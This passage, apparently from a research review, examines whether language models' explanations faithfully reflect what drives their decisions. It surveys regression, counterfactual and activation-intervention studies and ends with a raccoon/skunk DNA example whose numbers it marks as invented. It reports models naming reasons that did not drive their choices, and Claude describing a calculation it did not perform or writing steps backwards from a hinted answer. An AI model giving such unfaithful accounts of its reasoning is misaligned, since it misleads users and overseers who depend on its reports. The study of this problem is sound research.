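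The regression could also be wrong. It adds up the attributes separately, so it would miss a model that cared about a drug's convenience only when the drug was safe. Freedman and Toni tried two more flexible alternatives. The first gave an advantage of two grades its own weight, which need not be double the weight for one grade. The second looked up how often the model had chosen A for each exact combination of differences, which in principle allows any interaction. Neither changed the results much:

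| | Additive weights | Separate weights for one and two grades | Lookup by combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted | 80.4% | 80.5% | 80.6% |
| Named attribute matched the driver | 61.0% | 60.9% | 60.5% |

The lookup is a weaker check than it appears. Four differences with five possible values each give 625 combinations, but each theme had only 400 training problems, so many combinations must have had little or no data. For those, the lookup falls back on the predictions of the first alternative. All three methods could therefore have missed an interaction that showed up in only a few combinations.

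### Editing the named attribute and the fitted driver

If the named attribute and the fitted driver disagree, either could be right. Freedman and Toni settled this with counterfactual edits on a smaller set of problems. They either removed the information about one attribute or gave both options a "medium" grade on it. The second edit sets Δ*ⱼ* to zero, which removes exactly the contribution the regression assigns to that attribute.

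Attributes with larger weights generally had larger effects when edited, so the weights were a reasonable guide to what changed the models' choices. For Ministral choosing software, reliability had 38% of the total weight and 37% of the total effect of equalising, and the other three attributes came in the same order on both measures. For Qwen choosing policies, the middle two attributes swapped places between the two measures.

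Then they looked at 314 test cases in which the named attribute and the driver differed.

| Attribute edited | Choice changed after removal | Choice changed after equalising |
|---|---|---|
| Driver according to the regression | 186 (59%) | 187 (60%) |
| Attribute the model named | 113 (36%) | 96 (31%) |

The regression was a better guide to the model's choices than the reasons the model gave, although it didn't use those reasons as input. This is the strongest evidence in the study that some of the reasons were wrong, since it doesn't depend on trusting the regression. But the named attributes also had some influence. Editing one changed the choice about a third of the time, though some of those choices might have changed anyway because answers varied between runs. In many of these cases, the model probably named a factor that had some influence and left out one that had more, which counts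 as an omission rather than a false citation by the standard used here.

The reasons were also less stable than the choices. In another test, two of the models chose between two cybersecurity plans for a hospital, described by six attributes instead of four. Making the plans equal on one attribute changed GPT-5-mini's choice in 9–24% of cases, depending on the attribute, and changed the reason it named in 17–43%. The ranges for Qwen3-14B were similar. Some of this difference is expected, because there were six possible reasons but only two options, and a sensible model would stop naming an attribute on which the plans tied.

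Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs". They take the idea from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that a belief consists of stable patterns in outward behaviour, not hidden internal structure. They claim only a weak version of this view, for decisions of this kind. On that view, whether a model "believes" that DNA makes an animal a raccoon would depend mostly on how it sorts animals across many cases, and its explanation would count as just one more piece of behaviour.

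### Asking models for their weights

Other researchers have asked models to report how heavily they weigh each attribute, which allows a finer comparison than asking for a single reason. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had five random attribute weights between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data showed 50 of each character's choices and never mentioned the weights.

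The researchers then estimated the weights each model had learned by fitting a logistic regression to its new choices. They asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute in separate conversations, so it couldn't infer the answer from its choices. It also couldn't infer the weights from common sense, because they were random.

The table gives the correlation between the reported and fitted weights. "Reporting practice" means further training on examples of accurate reports about characters that are not in the test.

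| Preferences tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in, no reporting practice | .54 | .50 |
| Trained in, after reporting practice | .74 | .75 |
| Already present, no reporting practice | .46 | .40 |
| Already present, after reporting practice | .71 | .70 |

The original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, gave reports that had almost no correlation with the trained weights (.10 and −.01). So the trained models had learned something about their own preferences that they could describe. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found in people is about .80.

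This result is more favourable than Freedman and Toni's, but the two are hard to compare. A correlation over hundreds of weights can be quite high even if the model often names the wrong attribute as the most important in a particular choice. The raccoon case most resembles the preferences the model already had, since nobody trains a model on random rules for classifying animals. Reports of those preferences were the least accurate before practice. They are also the easiest to get right by common sense, because the model's choices probably follow common sense too.

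A model can also learn to choose well before it can describe how it chooses. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models of several sizes and compared copies saved at different points in training. Early in training, the weights fitted to the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters correlated at .82 with the target weights, but at only .25 with the weights the model reported. Later, the correlations were .92 and .83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues could not explain.

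The early 32-billion-parameter model had learned to apply a rule that it could not yet describe. A false appeal to DNA would be the reverse, where the model can describe a rule but doesn't apply it.

A model can report accurately on a decision without having observed itself making it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the models in Plunkett's study may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves, a possibility that Plunkett and colleagues accept. Stored knowledge may be good enough for a user who wants to know what a model usually goes by, but it would fail when the model departs from its usual priorities.

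*Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) makes an older and much looser comparison. Mao and Zhao had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose one applicant from each of 10,000 pairs of imaginary applicants for immigration to the United States, fitted weights to the choices, and separately interviewed the models about their priorities. In one pair, GPT-4 preferred an applicant who had visited on a tourist visa to one who had once entered illegally, and gave the legal entry as its main reason. This is consistent with its fitted weights, since it almost always rejected applicants with an illegal entry. GPT-3.5 chose the other applicant and cited her fluent English, profession and experience. Mao and Zhao did not turn such comparisons into a score, so the paper doesn't show how often the explanations were right.

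### What carries over to essences

DNA, parentage and looks go together in real animals, so a regression needs invented cases that include every combination of them. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) did this with imaginary freelancers. They combined skills, experience, pay, reputation and other traits into 10,800 profiles, paired each with 16 projects, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the chance of hiring. A weighted sum of the traits accounted for 90% of the variation in its ratings. A set of stories could vary an animal's stated DNA, parentage, looks and habits in the same way, and the fitted weights would show which of them usually determined the model's classification.

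Average weights can hide differences between cases. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a freelancer's apparent gender and ethnicity had little effect on the average rating, but that signs of competence counted differently for different groups. Similarly, a model might rely on appearance only when a story doesn't mention DNA. A single weight for appearance, averaged over all the stories, would then be wrong both for stories that mention DNA and for those that don't.

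The greater difficulty is that a model may infer an essence the prompt doesn't mention, whereas Freedman and Toni's prompts stated every attribute. A regression can estimate a weight only for something that varies and that the researcher has recorded. If no story mentions DNA, the regression can't estimate a weight for it, even if the model infers DNA every time and relies on it entirely. DNA's influence would then show up in the weight of whatever the model inferred it from, such as parentage.

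Researchers can record an inferred factor by asking the model about it. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 21 models that judge which of two chatbot replies is better. They asked each model separately to compare the replies on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and fitted weights to the model's own answers. The weights were reproducible for each model (reliability of .91 to .99) and differed considerably between models. A researcher could likewise ask whether the altered animal still has raccoon DNA, and use the answer to predict the verdict.

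That prediction could succeed even if the model did not use DNA to categorise the animal. A model might choose "raccoon" because of the story's first line and then infer that the animal has raccoon DNA, so the two answers would agree perfectly. Stating the DNA in the story avoids this problem, but the weight then applies only to stated DNA. Cao and colleagues say that their weights describe a judge's behaviour, "not its internal computation".

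Category verdicts may also be too uniform for this method. People and models make inconsistent choices about drugs and software, and the regression uses that inconsistency to estimate the weights. If a model called every altered animal a raccoon, the weights could not be estimated. If the stated DNA determined every verdict, the best-fitting weight for DNA would grow without limit, and the researcher would have to restrain it artificially. The most useful estimates would come from stories in which the factors conflict and the model's verdicts are divided.

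## Interventions on internal representations

To find which internal variable determines a model's verdict, researchers have to change that variable inside the network and leave the prompt alone. Fitted weights and prompt edits cannot identify it. If a researcher edits the raccoon story to say that surgeons replaced the animal's DNA with a skunk's, the model may infer that the animal's organs are different or that its young will have stripes, or it may just treat the text as a story about turning raccoons into skunks. Any of these could change its verdict.

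### Copying part of one run into another

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment in a text, and each layer of the network updates the list. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, a base and a source, and copies part of the source's activations into the base run without changing the base prompt's text. If the copied part represents the animal's DNA, the model should answer the base prompt as if only the DNA were different.

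Anthropic made a similar swap with the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The question stayed the same, so the answer must have depended on the intermediate step.

Researchers could also copy activations into a raccoon story that doesn't mention DNA. The activations would come from a story in which surgeons replace the DNA, and only the part representing the DNA would be copied. This would test a property the model has to infer, because the prompt would still say nothing about DNA. The main difficulty would be identifying which part of the activations to copy.

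### Information that a model has but may not use

Researchers often look for a variable by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read it from the activations. A probe that could tell whether an animal's DNA had changed might not show that the model keeps track of DNA, because the probe may have learned the distinction in its own training. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, note that on some tasks probes have done almost as well with randomised labels as with real ones.

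To address this, they train the probe twice, once on the real variable and once on a variable from an invented set of rules that is at least as easy to learn. If the probe does better on the real variable, some of its success must come from the language model. They applied this to a model trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid, where alternative rules are easy to write. They acknowledge that writing them is much harder outside artificial settings. For DNA, someone would have to work out what human writing would look like if genetics worked differently.

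Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* shows that this can mean little. The study put the numbers from 4 to 20 into ordinary sentences and measured how far apart each model's activations were for every pair of numbers. In all six models, activations for numbers on opposite sides of 10 were further apart than the numbers' sizes alone would predict. The models showed no such jump at 15, where the number of digits stays the same, or at the point where people start calling a temperature hot instead of cold.

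The models also had to classify numbers as having one digit or two. Gemma's answers switched at exactly 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12, while the other four models did not identify the boundary. Mistral's answers depended almost entirely on the order of the options, Phi also could not reliably identify the larger of two numbers, and the test was uninformative for the base version of Llama, which had no instruction tuning. The failure of the instruction-tuned Llama is the most informative, because that model compared numbers almost perfectly and had a clear internal boundary at 10, but its answers about digits never switched.

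In the same Llama model, a probe classified numbers as below 10 or not with perfect accuracy throughout the middle layers. To test whether the model used this information, the study pushed the activations along the probe's direction and measured how much this changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger. The study defined confidence as the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, and this gap averaged about 8.

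| Layer | Change when pushed along the category direction | Change when pushed in a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The push had almost no effect at layers 16 and 23, where the probe was perfectly accurate. It raised confidence at one early layer (5) and lowered it at the other (8). A researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy would therefore have picked one where the push had little effect.

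The later layers might still use the category. A model can compare 7 and 12 without counting their digits, and the direction might matter more for some other question. Whether a model uses a piece of information depends on which output is being tested. For example, a representation of raccoon DNA might determine what a model says about the animal's offspring but have no effect on what it calls the animal.

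### From birds to robins

Researchers have used interchange interventions to study property inheritance, a topic closer to category membership. When people are told that birds have some unfamiliar property, they readily infer that robins have it too. Sloman found in 1998 that people were more willing to extend a property from birds to robins than to penguins, even though they agreed that both were birds. They may therefore have been relying on similarity rather than on taxonomy, the knowledge that robins and penguins are kinds of bird.

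Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked the same question about four small, now dated models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They used an invented property so that the models could not rely on facts they had learned. Typically, they asked a model whether robins are daxable, given that birds are daxable.

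They used two measures of similarity, one based on the contexts in which words occur and the other on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. For each measure, they assembled 4,032 pairs, half matching a category with one of its members and half matching it with a non-member. They chose the non-members so that some closely resembled the category and others did not resemble it at all. By the odd-one-out measure, a bee (0.92) is more similar to the category of birds than a penguin is (0.82).

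The models mostly followed taxonomy, but similarity also mattered. They gave the taxonomically correct answer, yes for members and no for non-members, in 79–85% of cases with the odd-one-out pairs and 84–90% with the others. The probability of "yes" also correlated with similarity, at 0.59–0.68 on the odd-one-out measure and 0.26–0.42 on the other. These correlations alone are weak evidence that similarity mattered, because members of a category also tend to resemble it. But when members were compared only with members, and non-members only with non-members, the models were still more likely on average to say yes to similar pairs.

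Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for where taxonomy had its effect inside each model. They hypothesized that the model determines whether the second thing is a kind of the first, checks that the property is the same, and answers accordingly. To test the taxonomic step, they could use a question about birds and robins as the base and one about birds and orchids as the source. Copying the source's value for "is a kind of" into the base run should change the answer from yes to no, even though the base prompt still mentions robins.

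Nobody knows in advance which activations hold that value, and it may be spread over many of them. The researchers therefore used distributed alignment search, which rotates the list of activations so that each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, swaps some of the new coordinates between the two runs, and rotates the result back. They trained the rotation on 3,000 questions to make the swaps produce the expected answers as often as possible. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new cases in which a swap gave the answer the hypothesis predicts.

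A search that aims for the right answers might create an effect the model doesn't normally have. To check for this, the researchers repeated the search with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no", and the scores were always lower. The location of the effect also made sense. In the larger Gemma model, swaps worked best at the end of the second noun, in layers 10 to 20, and did little at the first noun.

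The most informative test used only pairs in which taxonomy and similarity conflicted, such as bird–penguin and bird–bee. The table gives the results for the odd-one-out measure.

| Model | Ordinary answers that were correct | Swap accuracy, all kinds of pair | Swap accuracy, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
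| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Similarity affected the results of the swap, with accuracy for Gemma 2 9B falling from 0.85 to 0.67. If the swapped coordinates had held only taxonomy, similarity should have made no difference. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are fundamentally entangled in the models' representations.

The models' own mistakes probably explain part of the fall. On mixed pairs, the swaps did about as well as the models when answering normally, and conflicting pairs are the ones where similarity favours the wrong answer. If Gemma represents a bee as something close to a kind of bird, copying that value will give the wrong result however well the search has worked. Similarity would still be affecting the value the model uses for taxonomy. But one search isn't enough to rule out a purer taxonomic variable elsewhere in the network, and the extent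 of the entanglement depends on how similarity is measured. With similarity based on word contexts, the score for the same model fell only from 0.90 to 0.85.

In another version, the researchers trained the search only on pairs where taxonomy and similarity agreed, such as bird and eagle, or bird and cabinet. In every model, the coordinates it found worked much less well on pairs where taxonomy and similarity conflicted. The same would probably happen in a search for a representation of DNA that used only ordinary animals, whose DNA and looks agree. Much of what that search found might represent looks.

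The questions tested property inheritance (whether robins are daxable) rather than category membership (whether robins are birds). Sloman's participants withheld a property from penguins even though they fully accepted penguins as birds, and a model could do the same. The questions also concerned whole categories, while the raccoon story concerns one animal that has had surgery. So the results don't show that a model would classify that animal by its looks.

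### Removing the concepts that an explanation cites

Rodriguez and colleagues did not ask the models to explain their answers. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) had a model sort news articles and legal texts by topic and then explain its choices. They tested whether the model's internal representations of the concepts it cited influenced its answers.

Another model, Qwen3-32B, reads the explanation and picks out the concepts it cites from a fixed list. For each concept, the researchers find a direction in the activations by averaging over texts that contain the concept and subtracting the average over texts that don't. Then they run the model on the original article again, subtracting this direction in the layers where a probe can detect the concept. They vary the strength of the subtraction, λ, from 0 to 1 and record *p*, the probability of the model's original answer:

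*p* = β₀ + β₁λ

The slope β₁ measures how much removing the concept changes the probability. If it is not reliably different from zero, the concept counts as having no influence. The faithfulness score is the share of the cited concepts that count as influential. (As printed, the formula counts concepts with a positive slope, which would mean that removing them made the answer more likely. Presumably the sign is a slip, since removing a concept that supported the answer should make the answer less likely.)

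| Model | News, correct answers | News, wrong answers | Legal, correct answers | Legal, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

Explanations of correct answers scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, but model size did not reliably predict the score. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored lower than the 9-billion-parameter one in all four columns. Failed explanations sometimes cited business concepts for articles the model had classified as world news, or the reverse.

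This method tests for false citation, which insertion tests of explanations mostly miss, and it works even for concepts that don't appear in the prompt. But it scores only the concepts an explanation cites, so it misses omissions. A model that named one influential concept and left out ten others would get a perfect score. The method also gives a concept with a small but reliable effect the same credit as one that determined the answer.

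A concept direction made this way could easily be wrong for DNA, because the difference between stories that mention DNA and stories that don't would mostly capture DNA as a topic. A verdict about the raccoon depends on whether the animal still has raccoon DNA, so the stories would all have to mention DNA and differ in what had happened to it.

Bhan and colleagues also tested questions that need an intermediate step. For example, to name the home country of the director of *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer "Sweden". The researchers took the name the model gave in its explanation and checked whether a tool that turns activations into text could find it inside the model. When the model answered correctly, the tool found the name in 48% of cases for the smallest Gemma model and 69% for the largest.

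This part of the work involved no intervention, so finding a name shows only that it was present. Failing to find a name doesn't prove that the explanation was false, because the tool may have missed it. Even when the models answered correctly, the tool found the correct intermediate name only 48–65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes go straight from the film to the country. If so, an explanation that mentions Bergman would be wrong about how the model reached its answer, even if its facts about the film were right.

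They also tried to correct explanations by adding a "faithfulness" direction to the activations as the model wrote. By the same measure, this made 9–11% of the Gemma models' unfaithful explanations for these questions faithful. There is probably no single faithfulness direction for all tasks. In the largest Gemma, the directions for news and legal texts were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of 0.49), but those for legal texts and the two-step questions were partly opposed (−0.37).

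### A described method and a traced one

Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found a clear mismatch between the model's computation and its explanation. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes adding the digits in columns and carrying the 1.

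Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing sums. A model that learned from school biology to cite DNA could likewise have its own way of sorting animals, but the arithmetic case doesn't show that it does.

In the same work, the researchers also examined reasoning that Claude wrote before its answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, they found features for the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. A model can therefore report one calculation faithfully and invent another, so the accuracy of its explanations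 in one area is weak evidence of their accuracy in another.

The finding about addition is more secure than the failure to find a calculation. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that the tools themselves may produce some of what they appear to reveal. The researchers could therefore have missed a calculation that did take place. For addition, they found a method that differed from the one Claude described, although column addition might conceivably have played some part in the computation they did not capture.

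### Which contents a model can report

Claude's description of carrying the 1 raises the question of how much of its processing a model could report at all. Researchers at Anthropic address this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, they found the internal direction that, averaged over a thousand varied prompts, most increases the model's tendency to produce it now or later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and they correspond to the words the model is ready to produce.

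Some of those words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the list included "halfway" and "done". Similarly, a model's list could include "DNA" when it reads the raccoon story, even if the story doesn't mention DNA.

Most of the model's features lie outside this reportable set. When the researchers suppressed the set, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. If calling the altered animal a raccoon is one of those automatic inferences, the model may have no reportable representation of what produced that answer. An explanation that cites DNA would then have to be based on something else.

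Finding "DNA" on the list wouldn't show that the explanation is faithful either. A model that has just read about a surgically altered animal may be ready to mention DNA because a question about it is likely to follow, whether or not DNA affected the verdict. The method also detects only concepts that a single word or fragment expresses, so it might find "DNA" or "genetic" but not the claim that the animal's DNA is still a raccoon's.

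### What a "same DNA" direction would have to show

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent whether an altered animal still has its original DNA. To show that the model uses this information to decide what the animal is, they would need to confirm both that the direction represents it and that the model uses the direction when it names the animal.

Researchers would have to find the direction using stories that vary DNA independently of looks, parentage and habits. Half the stories should start with a raccoon and half with a skunk. Unchanged DNA means a skunk in the skunk stories, so a direction for "same DNA" can't simply be one that makes the model say "raccoon". Reversing the direction should switch the model's answer from "raccoon" to "skunk" in the raccoon stories, and the other way round in the skunk stories. It should also change the model's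 answer about what a genetic test would show, but not its answer about the colour of the animal's fur. Changes of the same size in random directions should have much less effect.

A direction could pass all of these checks but represent the verdict itself, "still the same kind of animal". Reversing the direction would then change what the model calls the animal, and the model might infer the genetic test result from the new name. To rule this out, the researchers would need stories in which the model treats the DNA as unchanged but classifies the animal as a different kind, or the reverse. There would be no such stories if the model's verdict always agreed with the DNA. In that case, the best evidence that the direction represents a reason for the verdict would be an effect in early layers, before a probe can read the verdict.

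Inserting a state and removing one also test different things. If researchers copy a "changed DNA" state into the model's processing of the original raccoon story and the model outputs "skunk", they have shown only that changed DNA can change a verdict, which an edited prompt can also show. To test whether DNA supported the original verdict, they would have to remove the "same DNA" state already there, for example by replacing it with its average over many stories, and see whether "raccoon" became less likely.

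If nothing happens, the explanation may still be faithful. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four models to find out why directions that detect a concept so often fail to control it. They express the effect of a small push along a direction **v** as the product of three factors:

effect ≈ σ(J**v**) × σ(**r**) × Corr(**r**, J**v**)

Here J**v** is the change the push makes to the model's scores for every possible next word, and **r** is 1 for the words of interest and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor is large if the push affects the output at all, and the third is large if the push favours the words of interest. In the experiments, a low value of the first factor reduced the effect by 84%, and a low value of the second reduced it by 95%. A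 poor alignment could reverse the effect, so that pushing towards a concept made the model less likely to express it.

The second factor, σ(**r**), is a particular problem in the raccoon story. It equals √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the current probability of "skunk". This is 0.5 when *q* is 50% but only about 0.03 when *q* is 0.1%, so the same push would have about a sixteenth of the effect, even if the direction represented DNA perfectly. A model that is nearly certain of its answer may therefore look as if it ignores DNA, and this test again works best on stories where the model is undecided.

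Shafran and Geva also found that the best direction for promoting a concept varies with context. A direction that changes how a model classifies raccoons might do nothing in a story about bees, or have the opposite effect. Researchers would therefore have to show that the direction works on new animals before drawing conclusions about how the model classifies animals in general.

If the model infers both that the raccoon's DNA is unchanged and that its parents were raccoons, removing the state for only one of these inferences may change nothing, as with the tweet that contained two negative words. The researchers would therefore also have to remove both states together.

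## A worked test of an answer that cites DNA

No published study seems to have directly tested the essentialist justifications that language models give. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) addressed a related question by testing twelve models on general statements such as "Ducks lay eggs". Seven models rated properties like laying eggs, which only a minority of a kind has, as more characteristic of the kind than properties that people consider more common. These models seem to distinguish what is characteristic of a kind from what is merely frequent. But the statements were about whole kinds, not an individual animal that looks like one species and has the DNA of another.

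Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. The following example uses only invented numbers, so it shows how to interpret such a test but doesn't predict what a real model would do.

### Eight stories about one animal

In the example, researchers write a short story about an animal born to two raccoons or two skunks. Scientists perform a procedure on its cells, and a laboratory then finds either raccoon DNA or skunk DNA in all of them. The animal has either a black mask and a ringed tail or a black coat with a white stripe. Combining these options gives eight versions. The model reads one version at a time, answers whether the animal is a raccoon or a skunk, and gives its reason. The researchers collect 100 answers to each version.

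Every version includes the procedure, because skunk DNA in a raccoon's offspring would otherwise make no sense. No version calls the animal a raccoon or a skunk, or says that it "looks like" one, since either wording could influence the verdict.

Eight versions are few enough to write by hand. Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o write hundreds of edited questions, and some contained mistakes. One edit that should have swapped two people's races also swapped their genders. Another removed the word "man" from a patient's description but left "he" later in the text.

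Suppose the model's verdicts follow this formula, where each factor is 1 for raccoon and 0 for skunk:

P(raccoon) = 0.10 + 0.05 × DNA + 0.20 × parentage + 0.60 × appearance

This model goes mostly by looks. The table gives the expected results for each version, rounded to whole answers.

| DNA | Parents | Appearance | "Raccoon" verdicts per 100 (invented) | Answers citing DNA per 100 (invented) |
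|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | Raccoon | Raccoon | 95 | 90 |
| Raccoon | Raccoon | Skunk | 35 | 33 |
| Raccoon | Skunk | Raccoon | 75 | 71 |
| Raccoon | Skunk | Skunk | 15 | 14 |
| Skunk | Raccoon | Raccoon | 90 | 10 |
| Skunk | Raccoon | Skunk | 30 | 67 |
| Skunk | Skunk | Raccoon | 70 | 29 |
| Skunk | Skunk | Skunk | 10 | 86 |

The model answers "raccoon" 55% of the time on average when the DNA is a raccoon's and 50% when it is a skunk's, so the effect of DNA is 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.20 for parentage and 0.60 for appearance. Because every combination occurs equally often, the researchers can compare simple averages instead of fitting a logistic regression.

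Each average comes from 400 answers, so the standard error of an effect (the typical size of its chance error) is at most √(0.25/400 + 0.25/400), or about 0.035. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of DNA is about −0.02 to 0.12. The researchers couldn't distinguish this effect from zero, but they could be confident that it was much smaller than the effect of appearance. They would need about 230 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05.

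An average can also hide a larger effect in one situation. If DNA made a difference of 0.20 when the animal had raccoon parents and a skunk's coat, and no difference otherwise, the average would still be 0.05, but citing DNA could be fair in that situation. The researchers might miss this because the standard error for a single pair of versions can be as high as 0.07.

Now suppose the model cites the factors at these rates.

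| Factor | Effect on the verdict (invented) | Answers that cite it (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.05 | 50% |
| Parentage | 0.20 | 24% |
| Appearance | 0.60 | 12% |

The less a factor matters, the more often the model cites it. The correlation between effects and citations, which is the basis of Matton and colleagues' faithfulness score, is about −0.89. But with only three factors, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 30% of the time even if effects and citations were unrelated. Matton and colleagues didn't rely on single questions alone, even though their questions contained an average of 4.5 concepts in one dataset and 10.5 in the other. The individual figures are more informative. The model cites DNA in half of its answers, but swapping the DNA changes the chance of "raccoon" by only five percentage points.

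### Reasons that follow the verdict

In this balanced set of stories, a factor with no influence would match half of the 800 verdicts by chance. DNA matches 420, slightly more than half. The model cites DNA in 95% of those 420 answers and in none of the other 380.

In the version with raccoon DNA, skunk parents and a skunk's coat, the model answers "skunk" 85 times and never mentions DNA in those answers. It answers "raccoon" 15 times and cites DNA in 14 of them. The animal's DNA is the same in all 100 answers, so it can't explain why only some of them cite it. If the researchers give the animal a raccoon's coat and change nothing else, the number of answers citing DNA rises from 14 to 71, because more of the answers now agree with the DNA.

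The sign of post hoc justification is that the model nearly always credits DNA when the DNA matches its verdict, even though DNA hardly affects the verdict. Leaving out DNA that doesn't match isn't necessarily a fault, because a faithful explanation of "skunk" wouldn't credit raccoon DNA either.

We can estimate how often a faithful model would cite DNA by assuming that it uses at most one factor for each verdict: DNA in 5% of cases, parentage in 20% and appearance in 60%. In the remaining 15%, it uses none of the three and answers "raccoon" two times out of three. This process produces exactly the probabilities in the formula. Faithful explanations would then cite DNA in 5% of answers and appearance in 60%. DNA would have decided only about one in ten of the verdicts that agree with it, but the model cites it in 95% of them. A real model might combine several factors at once. There would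 then be no single correct rate, but 95% would still be hard to justify.

The researchers should also record whether an answer gives DNA as the reason for its verdict or only mentions it. For example, "It's a skunk, although its DNA is a raccoon's" mentions DNA but acknowledges that the verdict goes against it. If a model often gave answers like this, readers would have reason not to expect its verdicts to follow DNA, but the invented model never gives them.

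### When the story leaves out the DNA

The researchers can also study stories that, like Keil's, don't mention DNA. They remove the procedure and the laboratory result and describe only the animal's parents and coat.

In another example with invented numbers, swapping the parents changes a different model's chance of answering "raccoon" by 0.60, and its explanations cite the animal's DNA. When the researchers restore the procedure and the laboratory result, the effect of parentage falls to 0.05, while DNA has an effect of 0.70.

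This pattern fits the idea that DNA is a mediator, meaning that the model infers the animal's DNA from its parents and classifies the animal by that DNA. Once the story states the DNA, the parents would have little further effect on the classification, just as Jane's intentions mattered little once the story described her mop. If so, the model's explanation could be faithful when it cites DNA, even if the story doesn't mention DNA.

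Parentage would still count as an omitted factor with an effect of 0.60 under Matton and colleagues' scoring. Under their instructions, mentioning a patient's pregnancy doesn't count as citing the patient's gender, because gender influences the answer only indirectly.

The researchers can also check whether the effects add up. If inferred DNA influences the verdict as much as stated DNA does, then

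0.60 = 0.05 + 0.70 × *k*

where *k* is how much changing the parents from skunks to raccoons raises the chance that the model infers raccoon DNA. Solving the equation gives a *k* of about 0.79. To measure *k* directly, the researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation what a genetic test would show.

A model with some knowledge of biology should almost always infer raccoon DNA from raccoon parents and skunk DNA from skunk parents, which would make *k* close to 1. The predicted effect of parentage would then be 0.75, not the observed 0.60. This gap would suggest that DNA affects the answers more when it appears in the story than when the model infers it. But with 100 answers per version, the gap could be only about twice its standard error, so the researchers would need more answers to be confident in it.

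The same results could also arise without mediation. The model might treat parentage and DNA as two clues to a vaguer "raccoon nature", and ignore the parents when a laboratory test provides a better clue. DNA would then affect the verdict only when the story states it.

### How stating the DNA can change the judgment

The sentence about DNA might also create the reliance on DNA that researchers are trying to detect. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found a similar problem when they had GPT-4o-mini act as a shopper. They varied the prices of 40 products and asked whether the shopper would buy them. When they raised a product's price, the model also assumed that competing products were more expensive. A model might similarly infer different DNA from different parents.

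Gui and Toubia then tried stating the competing price. The simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competing product. Real shoppers are often inattentive and care about things other than price. Stating the competing price kept the model from guessing it, but gave that price much more weight than it would have in a shop.

A laboratory result in an animal story could have the same effect. The model might have classified the animal directly by its parents and added DNA to the explanation afterwards. Once the story included a laboratory result, the model might classify by that instead. The effect of parentage would then fall from 0.60 to 0.05, as it would if DNA mediated it, but the original explanation would still be false.

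People fill in missing information too. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gives the example of a hiring manager who might guess the usual wage from what the applicants ask for. So such guesses are no reason to dismiss a model's judgments, but researchers need to know which guesses affected those judgments.

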